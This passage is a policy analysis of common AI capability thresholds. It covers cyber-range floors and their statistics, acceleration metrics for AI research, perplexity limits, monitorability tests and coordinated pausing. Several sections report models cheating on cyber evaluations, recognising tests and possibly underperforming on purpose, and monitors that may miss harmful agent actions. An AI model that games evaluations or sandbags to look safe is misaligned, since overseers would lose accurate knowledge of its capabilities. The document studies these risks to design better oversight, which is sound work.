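AISI originally tested models on public capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI, so the institute began building cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending.

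Anterola and colleagues chose this test by much the same criteria they used for biology, which they took from Murray and co-authors. Its main strength is that it measures success at a whole attack. AISI had tested models on it over time, but nobody else had reproduced the results, so it was only partly validated.

The proposed rule has four parts:

- The developer or an auditor fixes the number of runs in advance.
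- Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).
- Every model uses the same test software.
- The floor triggers if the rate of complete attacks is "distinguishable from zero".

Zero is a natural focal point, whereas anyone proposing 5 percent would have to explain why not 4 or 6. Anterola and colleagues also argue that the first completions marked a real change, because no model released before 2026 had produced one. If the floor had been in force in April 2026, it would have applied to both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold of its own. A later section covers how the two companies responded.

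### A single success is enough

To keep the floor from depending on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval to be above zero. At 95 percent confidence, this lower bound is the true success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5 percent of the time.

The requirement has no effect, because the lower bound is zero with no successes and above zero with even one, however many runs there were. One success in 10 runs gives a bound of 0.25 percent, and one in 100 gives 0.025 percent. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one success", which is the standard it was meant to avoid.

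It also makes the result depend heavily on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent would reach the floor about 10 percent of the time in a test of 10 runs, but 63 percent of the time in a test of 100. A developer that wanted to stay below the floor would ask for as few runs as possible, so someone else should choose the number.

OpenAI has a similar rule for its own cyber ranges. According to the system card, the report OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 5 percent chance of success on each trial would pass 56 percent of the time, so some results can change by luck. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario about getting around a firewall, its successor GPT-5.4 failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it.

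There is still a good argument for counting a single success, because an attacker can try repeatedly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that price, a model that succeeded once in 20 attempts would cost about $1,700 per completed attack. Failed attempts might alert someone on a real network, but the simulated network has no penalty for setting off alarms. If developers want a cautious floor, they could drop the confidence bound, state the rule as "one success", and have people check that the successful run was genuine.

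### One, two or three out of ten

A stricter rule could require the lower bound to exceed 5 percent. Two successes in 10 would then fall short, with a lower bound of 2.5 percent, but three would be enough, with a lower bound of 6.7 percent. GPT-5.5's published scores have been 1, 2 and 3 out of 10, so only the highest would meet this rule.

Anterola and colleagues give AISI's result as 2 out of 10 and cite the system card, but the card as OpenAI published it on 23 April gives 1 out of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives the figure of 2 and attributes it to the report AISI released a week after the card. Later in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 3 out of 10 without explaining the increase.

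The reported score for Mythos Preview also rose, from 3 to 6 out of 10, but AISI explained that it had received a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model). The rise for GPT-5.5 could be due to extra runs, a different checkpoint or a change in grading. OpenAI had given AISI two checkpoints before release, one with fewer refusals.

| Completions in 10 runs | Lower bound | Model and source |
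|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (Anterola and colleagues) |
| 1 | 0.25% | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
| 2 | 2.5% | GPT-5.5 (Axios) |
| 3 | 6.7% | GPT-5.5 (AISI, May) |
| 6 | 26% | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (AISI, May) |

The discrepancy makes no difference under the proposed rule, because all three scores trigger the floor. But under the stricter rule, GPT-5.5 would have been below the floor in April and above it in May. Chance could easily explain the different scores. If the true rate were 20 percent, a test of 10 runs would produce one, two or three successes 77 percent of the time.

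Ten runs are too few for the stricter rule, because a model with a true rate of 20 percent would get the necessary three successes only 32 percent of the time. In a test of 50 runs, it would need seven successes and get them about 90 percent of the time. At $85 a run, 50 runs would cost about $4,250, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models.

Small tests are also weak evidence that a model is below the floor. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5 percent for models that failed all 10 runs, but ten failures show only that the rate is probably below 26 percent. Supporting the 5 percent claim with 95 percent confidence would take 59 failures in a row. Their argument that the first completions marked a real change holds up, but only with the later results. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had been equally capable, a split of 0 against 3 successes in that direction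 would have occurred about one time in ten, but a split of 0 against 6 only about one time in 200.

### What else changes the score

More trials reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if the test gives a misleading picture of the model.

Performance depends heavily on the token budget. According to Anterola and colleagues, raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's ranges by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every run at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed at 300 million. AISI sees the same effect on its shorter hacking tasks, which it caps at 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

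A fixed token budget makes scores comparable, but attackers' budgets are in money. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. One run with Claude Opus costs $85, which would pay for about 70 runs with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was too weak for this to matter on The Last Ones, but the same arithmetic will apply to stronger cheap models. A floor could also include a test of what a model can do for a fixed sum, such as $1,000.

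The test software, often called a scaffold or harness, lets the model run commands and keeps track of its actions. AISI deliberately uses a simple one for its shorter tasks and acknowledges that this lowers the scores. Anterola and colleagues want to keep the software fixed so that nobody can change a result by changing the tools. But the score would then fall further behind what attackers can do as they build better software. Testers could address this by running every model twice, once with the standard software and once with the best they can find, and applying the floor to the higher score.

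Models sometimes reach the goal in a way the testers didn't intend. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the rule counts a single success, one such run could trigger the floor. Testers shouldn't necessarily discard these runs, because finding an unexpected way into a system is a large part of hacking. Attacking the network by an unplanned route shows a relevant ability, while reading the answer from a badly placed file doesn't. The rule should specify in advance how to treat each case.

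A model may also recognise that someone is testing it and perform worse on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. In 22.1 percent of samples from its alignment tests, the model's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, compared with 11.7 percent for an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo also gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50 percent on a set of questions, but it scored 99.6 percent. The model suspected a test in 52 percent of those samples, and in some it correctly named the kind of test, so this result may not carry over to situations that it takes to be real. These results don't show that GPT-5.5 held back on cyber ranges, though a simulated company with no staff is probably fairly easy to recognise as a test.

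Holding back is the most serious of these problems for a floor, because it would make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model could complete the attack 60 percent of the time but deliberately failed in four runs out of five. Its measured success rate would average 12 percent, and it would have a 28 percent chance of failing all 10 runs.

Refusals can also hide an ability, as in OpenAI's biology tests. The floor should therefore apply to a version of the model with refusals reduced as far as possible, like the second checkpoint OpenAI gave AISI.

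A perfect score on The Last Ones would be little evidence that a model could attack well-defended companies. AISI judged that GPT-5.5's result might indicate that it can attack small companies with weak security once someone has gained access to the network. Such companies are easier to attack than the "reasonably hardened targets" OpenAI refers to. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High on broader evidence, including a test in which the model spent days looking for flaws in real, widely used software. It found promising leads but never produced a complete working attack, which OpenAI gave as a reason not to classify it as Critical.

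### Whether the test still works

The Last Ones is almost certainly too easy for the strongest models of late 2026, though no scores for them are known. After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive research. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no attack route built in on purpose.

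On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost per solution of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. "Every completed run" is vaguer than 6 out of 10 because it omits the total number of runs and how many did not finish.

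GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If GPT-6 Astra cost about the same per token, its median run used roughly 187 million, so most of its successful runs would have failed under a limit of 100 million. The two models would have received very different ratings under a common floor that copied the old budget, although both can do the job for a few hundred dollars.

Zero Energy has weaknesses too. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and nobody responded to the attack. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's security, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Still, the models received only a goal and had to invent some of the techniques they used,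 which is close to OpenAI's description of Critical.

Anterola and colleagues expected to need more than one threshold. Above the first completion of The Last Ones, they propose a threshold for finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and a higher one for complete attacks on hardened targets. For the middle threshold they suggest CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws. They describe it as unsaturated because the best score is about 20 percent, but that figure comes from a 2025 paper and is weak evidence about current models. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra found and exploited several zero-days in widely used software and mobile systems. Zero Energy, which took five months to build, would have been a natural test for the top threshold. But according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*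 (2026), AISI says a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

Developers who tie an agreement to one named test may therefore find that the test is out of date before they finish negotiating. They could instead agree on what each rung means and let an evaluator replace the test whenever frontier models start to pass it easily. To keep the standard steady, the evaluator could run old and new tests on the same older models. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy show that this test is harder than one GPT-5.5 could sometimes pass.

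The Last Ones can still be useful for testing models behind the frontier. In mid-2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2 on the range 10 times. GLM-5.2 was then the strongest model with downloadable weights on AISI's cyber tests, and it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had averaged 11 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, the first downloadable model able to complete the attack would be due between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned, however, that downloadable models might not repeat the sudden jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

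When an open-weight model crosses the floor, its developer will have fewer safeguards to choose from. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards and keep a copy, so the developer would have to run the test and decide how to respond before release.

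## Milestones for general capability and automated AI research

Some thresholds concern AI progress as a whole rather than a single dangerous skill such as hacking. The most important are those for automated AI research. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test for them or prepare defences, which would also make biological and cyber risks worse. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems would build their successors without human involvement. Because no past cases exist for estimating the expected harm, Anterola and colleagues base their common floor for automated research on the speed of AI progress.

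### Three descriptions of acceleration

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic's wording below dates from April 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Developer | How much faster | Compared with | For how long | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice as fast | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | One year, in Anthropic's explanation | It must be plausible that AI is a substantial cause |
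| OpenAI | Five times as fast | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated | Yes |

OpenAI gives two ways to reach its Critical level for self-improvement. One is to build a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other is to achieve "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3, "sped up to just 4 weeks", as an example.

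*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare releases, or specify how many months "several" means. It also argues that the line is too permissive, and a simple calculation supports this. If "several" means three, a developer could make 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before confirming that it had crossed the line. At four weeks per generation, that would be about three new generations of models.

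Google DeepMind's wording is even harder to test because it specifies no number or time period. It is compatible with almost any figure the other companies might agree on.

### Twice for a year, or five times for three months

Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can amount to the same quantity of extra progress. Let one unit be the progress that normally takes a year. At *k* times the normal rate for *T* years, a developer makes *kT* units of progress instead of *T*, so

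extra progress = (*k* − 1) × *T*

Anthropic's threshold gives (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 year. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's gives (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1 year. In both cases, the developer ends up one year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

The result is the same if capability grows exponentially. If the normal growth rate is *r*, then growing at *k* times that rate for *T* years multiplies capability by an extra factor of exp((*k* − 1)*rT*) compared with normal growth. This factor is exp(*r*) for both companies.

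The equivalence depends on both companies using the same baseline rate of progress. OpenAI uses the rate in 2024, while Anthropic's policy used the average from 2018 to 2024 until version 3.0. If progress in 2024 was already 1.5 times as fast as the longer average, OpenAI's fivefold speed would be 7.5 times Anthropic's baseline, and three months at that speed would put a developer about 1.6 years ahead of where Anthropic's baseline rate would have taken it.

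Anterola and colleagues set their common floor at five times the trend rate of progress. A model crosses it if it causes progress at that rate or faster for at least three months. They reason that only a more advanced model could produce so much progress so quickly. A company with a stricter threshold should not object to the floor, because its own threshold would require it to act sooner.

### Testing the floor on Mythos Preview

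The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its designers can add harder benchmarks as models improve, so it should stay useful longer than a single test. The rate of progress is the difference between two models' scores divided by the time between their releases.

Anterola and colleagues applied this to Mythos Preview, which had a score of 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. The comparison model has to be at least three months older, so they used Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier:

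(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

For the normal rate they took the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus, at 122, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 138:

(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year

The ratio for Mythos Preview is 2.66, which is below the floor. It rises to 3.29 when measured from Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 152 and was only 61 days older, but that is still too low.

The scores are approximate because Anterola and colleagues extracted them from the PDF of Anthropic's report. If every score were off by one point, the ratio could at worst be as low as 2.1 or as high as 3.4. Mythos Preview would be below the floor but above twice the normal rate anywhere in that range.

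That exposes a serious weakness in the fivefold floor. If Anthropic kept up a ratio of 2.66 for a year, it would make 2.66 years of normal progress and meet its own threshold of two, provided AI was plausibly a substantial cause. But the fivefold floor would never trigger at this speed, even after ten years, when Anthropic would be more than 16 years ahead of the trend.

The paper's equivalence suggests a better rule. If both thresholds are worrying because each represents a year of extra progress, the floor could trigger whenever a developer gains a year on the trend within any 12 months. At five times the normal rate of progress, it would trigger after three months, and at 2.66 times, after about seven. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic gained about 10 points on the trend, or 0.6 of a year. Without the 12-month window, a small error in the baseline would add up until it triggered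 the floor by itself.

Either version needs a fixed baseline. If developers recalculated the trend every year, each acceleration would become part of the next year's normal rate, so a company could double its speed repeatedly and never appear to break the trend.

### Late releases and late measurements

A developer can lower its measured rate by delaying a release. Suppose it finishes a model that scores 21 points more than the one it released three months ago. That is 84 points a year, or 5.1 times the normal rate, so releasing it now would trigger the floor. If the developer waits another three months, the measured rate falls to 42 points a year and the ratio to 2.6, although its staff have had the model all along. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this problem and would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, but outsiders would need an audit to learn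 that date.

The measurement is also backward-looking. Mythos Preview's score reflects the help that earlier models gave to the research that produced it, and its own effect shows up only in its successors' scores. Anterola and colleagues regard this lag as a reason for companies to accept the floor, since it makes a false alarm less likely. But it also delays the alarm until the developer already has a model that can speed up the next round of research.

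Anthropic's threshold covers progress that the company observes or expects, so it was able to declare the threshold met in November based on a forecast. A forecast gives earlier warning, but rivals would find it much harder to check than a difference between two scores.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic had still not found a sustained doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic raised the estimate to about 1.7 times in a later card, for Haiku 5.5.

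METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic had trained but not released, three of which had finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that with the public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace.

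The interval includes values on both sides of two, so it is unclear whether the pace has doubled. METR's broader judgement is that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks was about double that of March 2024 to October 2025, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3. Even a tripling would be far below the fivefold floor. If the floor had been in force, Anthropic could have declared its own threshold met in November without having any obligation to its rivals.

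METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

Attributing the acceleration to a cause is harder still. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it credited about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. Taken literally, that figure makes Anthropic's threshold harder to reach, because the threshold requires progress to double compared with a world without AI contributions, rather than compared with the past. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and the actual pace is only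 1.67 times that. The baseline period had some AI help too, which pushes the ratio back up by an unknown amount. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

OpenAI also sped up in 2026, but in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation. An equally large acceleration could therefore count under a threshold at one company but not at another. Anterola and colleagues suggest that rapid progress may deserve extra safeguards whatever causes it, because the other risks grow with it. Their approach is the better basis for a common minimum standard. Developers could then decide how to respond while they argue about the cause, because the need to respond would already be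 settled.

Rivals also can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but the redactions leave rivals relying on an outside group's word for a number near two. That is still better than relying on the company's word alone. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration.

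### Counting the work that AI does

Another approach is to measure AI's share of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the most important levels in between. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

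By August, Anthropic's Claude models were working at AL4 on 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic got these figures by first sorting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A rival with a different evaluator or list of tasks could get a very different percentage.

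The index also can't be converted into a speedup. If the 26 percent were a share of working time and AI did that part instantly, the remaining 74 percent would take as long as before, so the whole process would be at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. But AI also helps with most of the other work, and people can spend the time they save on new experiments, so the true effect could be larger. It could also be smaller if the difficult decisions are all in the part that people still lead. The jump from 1 to 26 percent may come partly from many tasks moving just past the boundary between AL3 and AL4.

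Staff opinion is weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these estimates very little weight, because respondents had put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. If the estimates were accurate, individual productivity would have risen about six times as much as the pace of progress.

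The index is most useful for a shared threshold as an early warning, alongside a measure of how fast research is progressing. If AI-led work reached 60 percent and progress had not sped up, developers would know that something else was holding research back. They would have a reason to look for another cause if progress sped up while the index stayed flat.

### How scoring rules move a milestone

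Any threshold that relies on benchmarks depends on how testers run them. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle benchmark, published two results for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software and 99.9 percent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. A company that had promised to pause at 90 percent could cite either score, and only the higher one would require it to pause.

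The higher score matters more for decisions about safeguards, as it does on the cyber ranges, because OpenAI can give those features to its own researchers or customers.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon can be much shorter if a higher success rate is required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but 27 minutes at 80 percent.

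The uncertainty grows as models approach the limit of the test. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to establish an upper bound. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on the scoring rule.

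The critique of OpenAI's red line proposes replacing it with a halt when an independent body judges that METR's 50 percent horizon has reached two months, or about 350 hours of full-time work. GPT-5.6 Sol was five doublings away from the halt if its horizon was 11 hours, but less than half a doubling away if its horizon was 270 hours. The proposal is much clearer than "several months" of generational improvement, but applying it would require a longer and harder set of tasks and an agreement on scoring.

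### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, recommends perplexity, a measure that does not involve tasks, together with other evaluations as the most promising way to define thresholds. In the post, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose two principles for shared standards. The first is to limit how far AI surpasses people, with limits that could change as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The second is the requirement, mentioned earlier, to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

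Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it reads as a sequence of tokens. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*, based on everything before it. For a text of *N* tokens, the average loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

and the perplexity is exp(*L*). An average loss of 2.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) gives a perplexity of 7.39, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.39 equally likely tokens. If the loss falls to 1.9, perplexity falls to 6.69.

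OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is *L* itself. Pachocki's essay connects several values with what the models could do. The middle column assumes natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
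| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities", as yet unknown |

Pachocki argues that most new abilities come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, and that later training mainly draws out what is already there. Benchmarks go out of date as models improve, whereas researchers have tracked perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for years. Pachocki also thinks that AI could find a rapid series of improvements to pretraining as early as 2027, and doubts that research on monitoring would keep up.

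He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other tests, and on a specific advance in monitoring they must achieve before exceeding it. He suggests neither a figure for that limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

A limit on perplexity would avoid the main flaw in the fivefold floor because perplexity measures a level instead of a speed. A developer that approached the limit slowly would still have to stop there, whether people or AI systems had made the progress. Since pretraining comes first, a developer could check a model against the limit before adding the training that turns a predictor into a capable agent.

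The drawback is that nobody knows in advance which abilities a model will have at a given value. Pachocki admits that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity. A limit of 0.70 might prevent something catastrophic or nothing in particular. This uncertainty is less of a problem for a limit on general capability, which is meant to cover dangers for which nobody has written a test. But it will be harder to persuade a company to stop at a number when no one can say what would happen if it continued.

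### What perplexity depends on

A model's perplexity depends first on the text used to measure it. OpenAI measured its published figures on its own codebase, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of training. A model trained mostly on code would do better on this test than an equally capable model trained more on books. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

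The tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, also changes the result. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500 nats. A model that divides the passage into 250 tokens has an average loss of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.39, while one that divides it into 200 longer tokens has an average loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.18. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score of 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, per byte.

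This may affect OpenAI's own graph. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for the new tokeniser OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that the amount of test text is small.

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokeniser, so the numbers are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called the access to OpenAI's test set a special case and suggested that other companies compare models using bits per byte and different test sets.

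The third problem is contamination. If a model has seen the test text during training, it can recall the text instead of predicting it. Memorising 5 percent of the tokens perfectly would lower an average loss of 2.0 to 1.9. On OpenAI's scale, memorising 8 percent would lower the loss from 0.76 to 0.70.

However, a cap would give companies a reason to make their models look worse, for example by leaving material like the test out of their training data, whereas a leaderboard encourages them to include it. If the cap were set in perplexity per token, a company could also make its model look worse by using longer tokens. An outside evaluator could counter this by choosing several kinds of text, keeping them secret and scoring the model on all of them in bits per byte.

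The largest gap in a limit based only on perplexity is that it misses improvements made after pretraining. Reasoning step by step greatly improves what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. The same is true of tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's time horizon grew roughly 90-fold, from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Even if the tokeniser hides some of the improvement in pretraining, a perplexity limit would have treated these two models as nearly the same.

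Developers would probably respond to such a limit by spending more on everything it doesn't measure. It would therefore need a second limit on the finished model, with reasoning and tools switched on, which would bring back all the difficulties with scoring. OpenAI's phrase "alongside other evaluations" leaves this part of the proposal undefined.

Finally, no one knows the lowest possible perplexity. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 on OpenAI's test would remove half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.60, but only 22 percent if it were 0.40. Pachocki expects small gains to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models get closer to the minimum, so later limits should be closer together, but no one can yet calculate how close.

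### Monitorability first

OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can see what a model is doing and why. Developers currently rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman's concern that this monitoring will become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki gives a successor to it as an example of the milestone developers might have to reach.

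The term "a successor" is too vague to determine whether a company may proceed. In a testable version, an outside team could plant 300 harmful actions among a model's ordinary work, and the monitor would have to catch them all. Catching all 300 would support a miss rate below 1 percent for actions of that kind, by the rule of thumb for trials without a failure.

The figures companies publish now don't support a claim like this. Anthropic reports that a monitor checked more than a billion decisions by its research agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. These figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed. A lower block rate next year might mean that the agents had become safer or that the monitor had become worse at catching harmful actions.

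Planting harmful actions also has a weakness, which is that models may recognise the test. Pachocki expects them to get better at this as their perplexity falls, so the evaluator would have to plant the actions in real work, where there is no sign of a test.

The proposal's least developed part is its comparison of AI with human ability. Its first principle limits AI relative to human abilities, but OpenAI's post, which calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", doesn't give the perplexity at which a model would match a person. Developers could agree on a value of 0.70 without agreeing on how far above human ability that is. To apply the first principle, they would need tests that people and models both take.

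By late November only OpenAI and Microsoft had published scores on the shared test set. thezvi wanted Anthropic to publish its own but noted that securities law might prevent this until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

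## Agreements to slow down at a shared threshold

Under the safety frameworks described so far, a test result binds only the company whose model produced it. A pacing agreement, in which developers or governments agree to limit how fast frontier capability advances, could make one company's result binding on the others. It could work through a contract between the companies, an auditor they all hire, or a law.

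The main attraction of these agreements is that no developer would have to stop alone. In both games described earlier, a developer does worst when it is careful and its rival goes fast. If a failed test stops everyone, the developer that failed loses time but does not fall behind its rivals.

### From a failed test to a joint pause

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a plan of this kind in five steps:

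1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold.

"Failing" means showing a dangerous ability, so a model that does well on a hacking test fails it. The pause covers training, fine-tuning, release and the publication of related research. Developers must also restrict access to similar models that are already on the market. They can't do that once the weights are public, so members would have to stop releasing frontier model weights.

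Suppose developers A, B and C hire the same auditor, and a model fails if it completes a simulated attack in 10 or more of 50 runs. A's unreleased model completes it in 12 runs. A stops training the model, cancels the release and restricts access to an older product built the same way. A also holds back a paper on its training method, moves the model to isolated machines and tightens security around the weights.

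The auditor tells B and C that a model has crossed the cyber threshold. B is halfway through training a model of about the same size and design. B's model hasn't failed any test, but B must stop the run, restrict access to similar products and publish nothing related. B can still work on safeguards and run its other models for customers. C's largest model is a tenth of the size, so C carries on.

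A then changes its model and asks for a new test. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for resuming stricter than the one for pausing. This would make it less likely that a retest ends the pause by luck. If A's changes achieved nothing and the model's true success rate is 20 percent, it would score below 10 out of 50 about 44 percent of the time, but below 5 only about 2 percent of the time.

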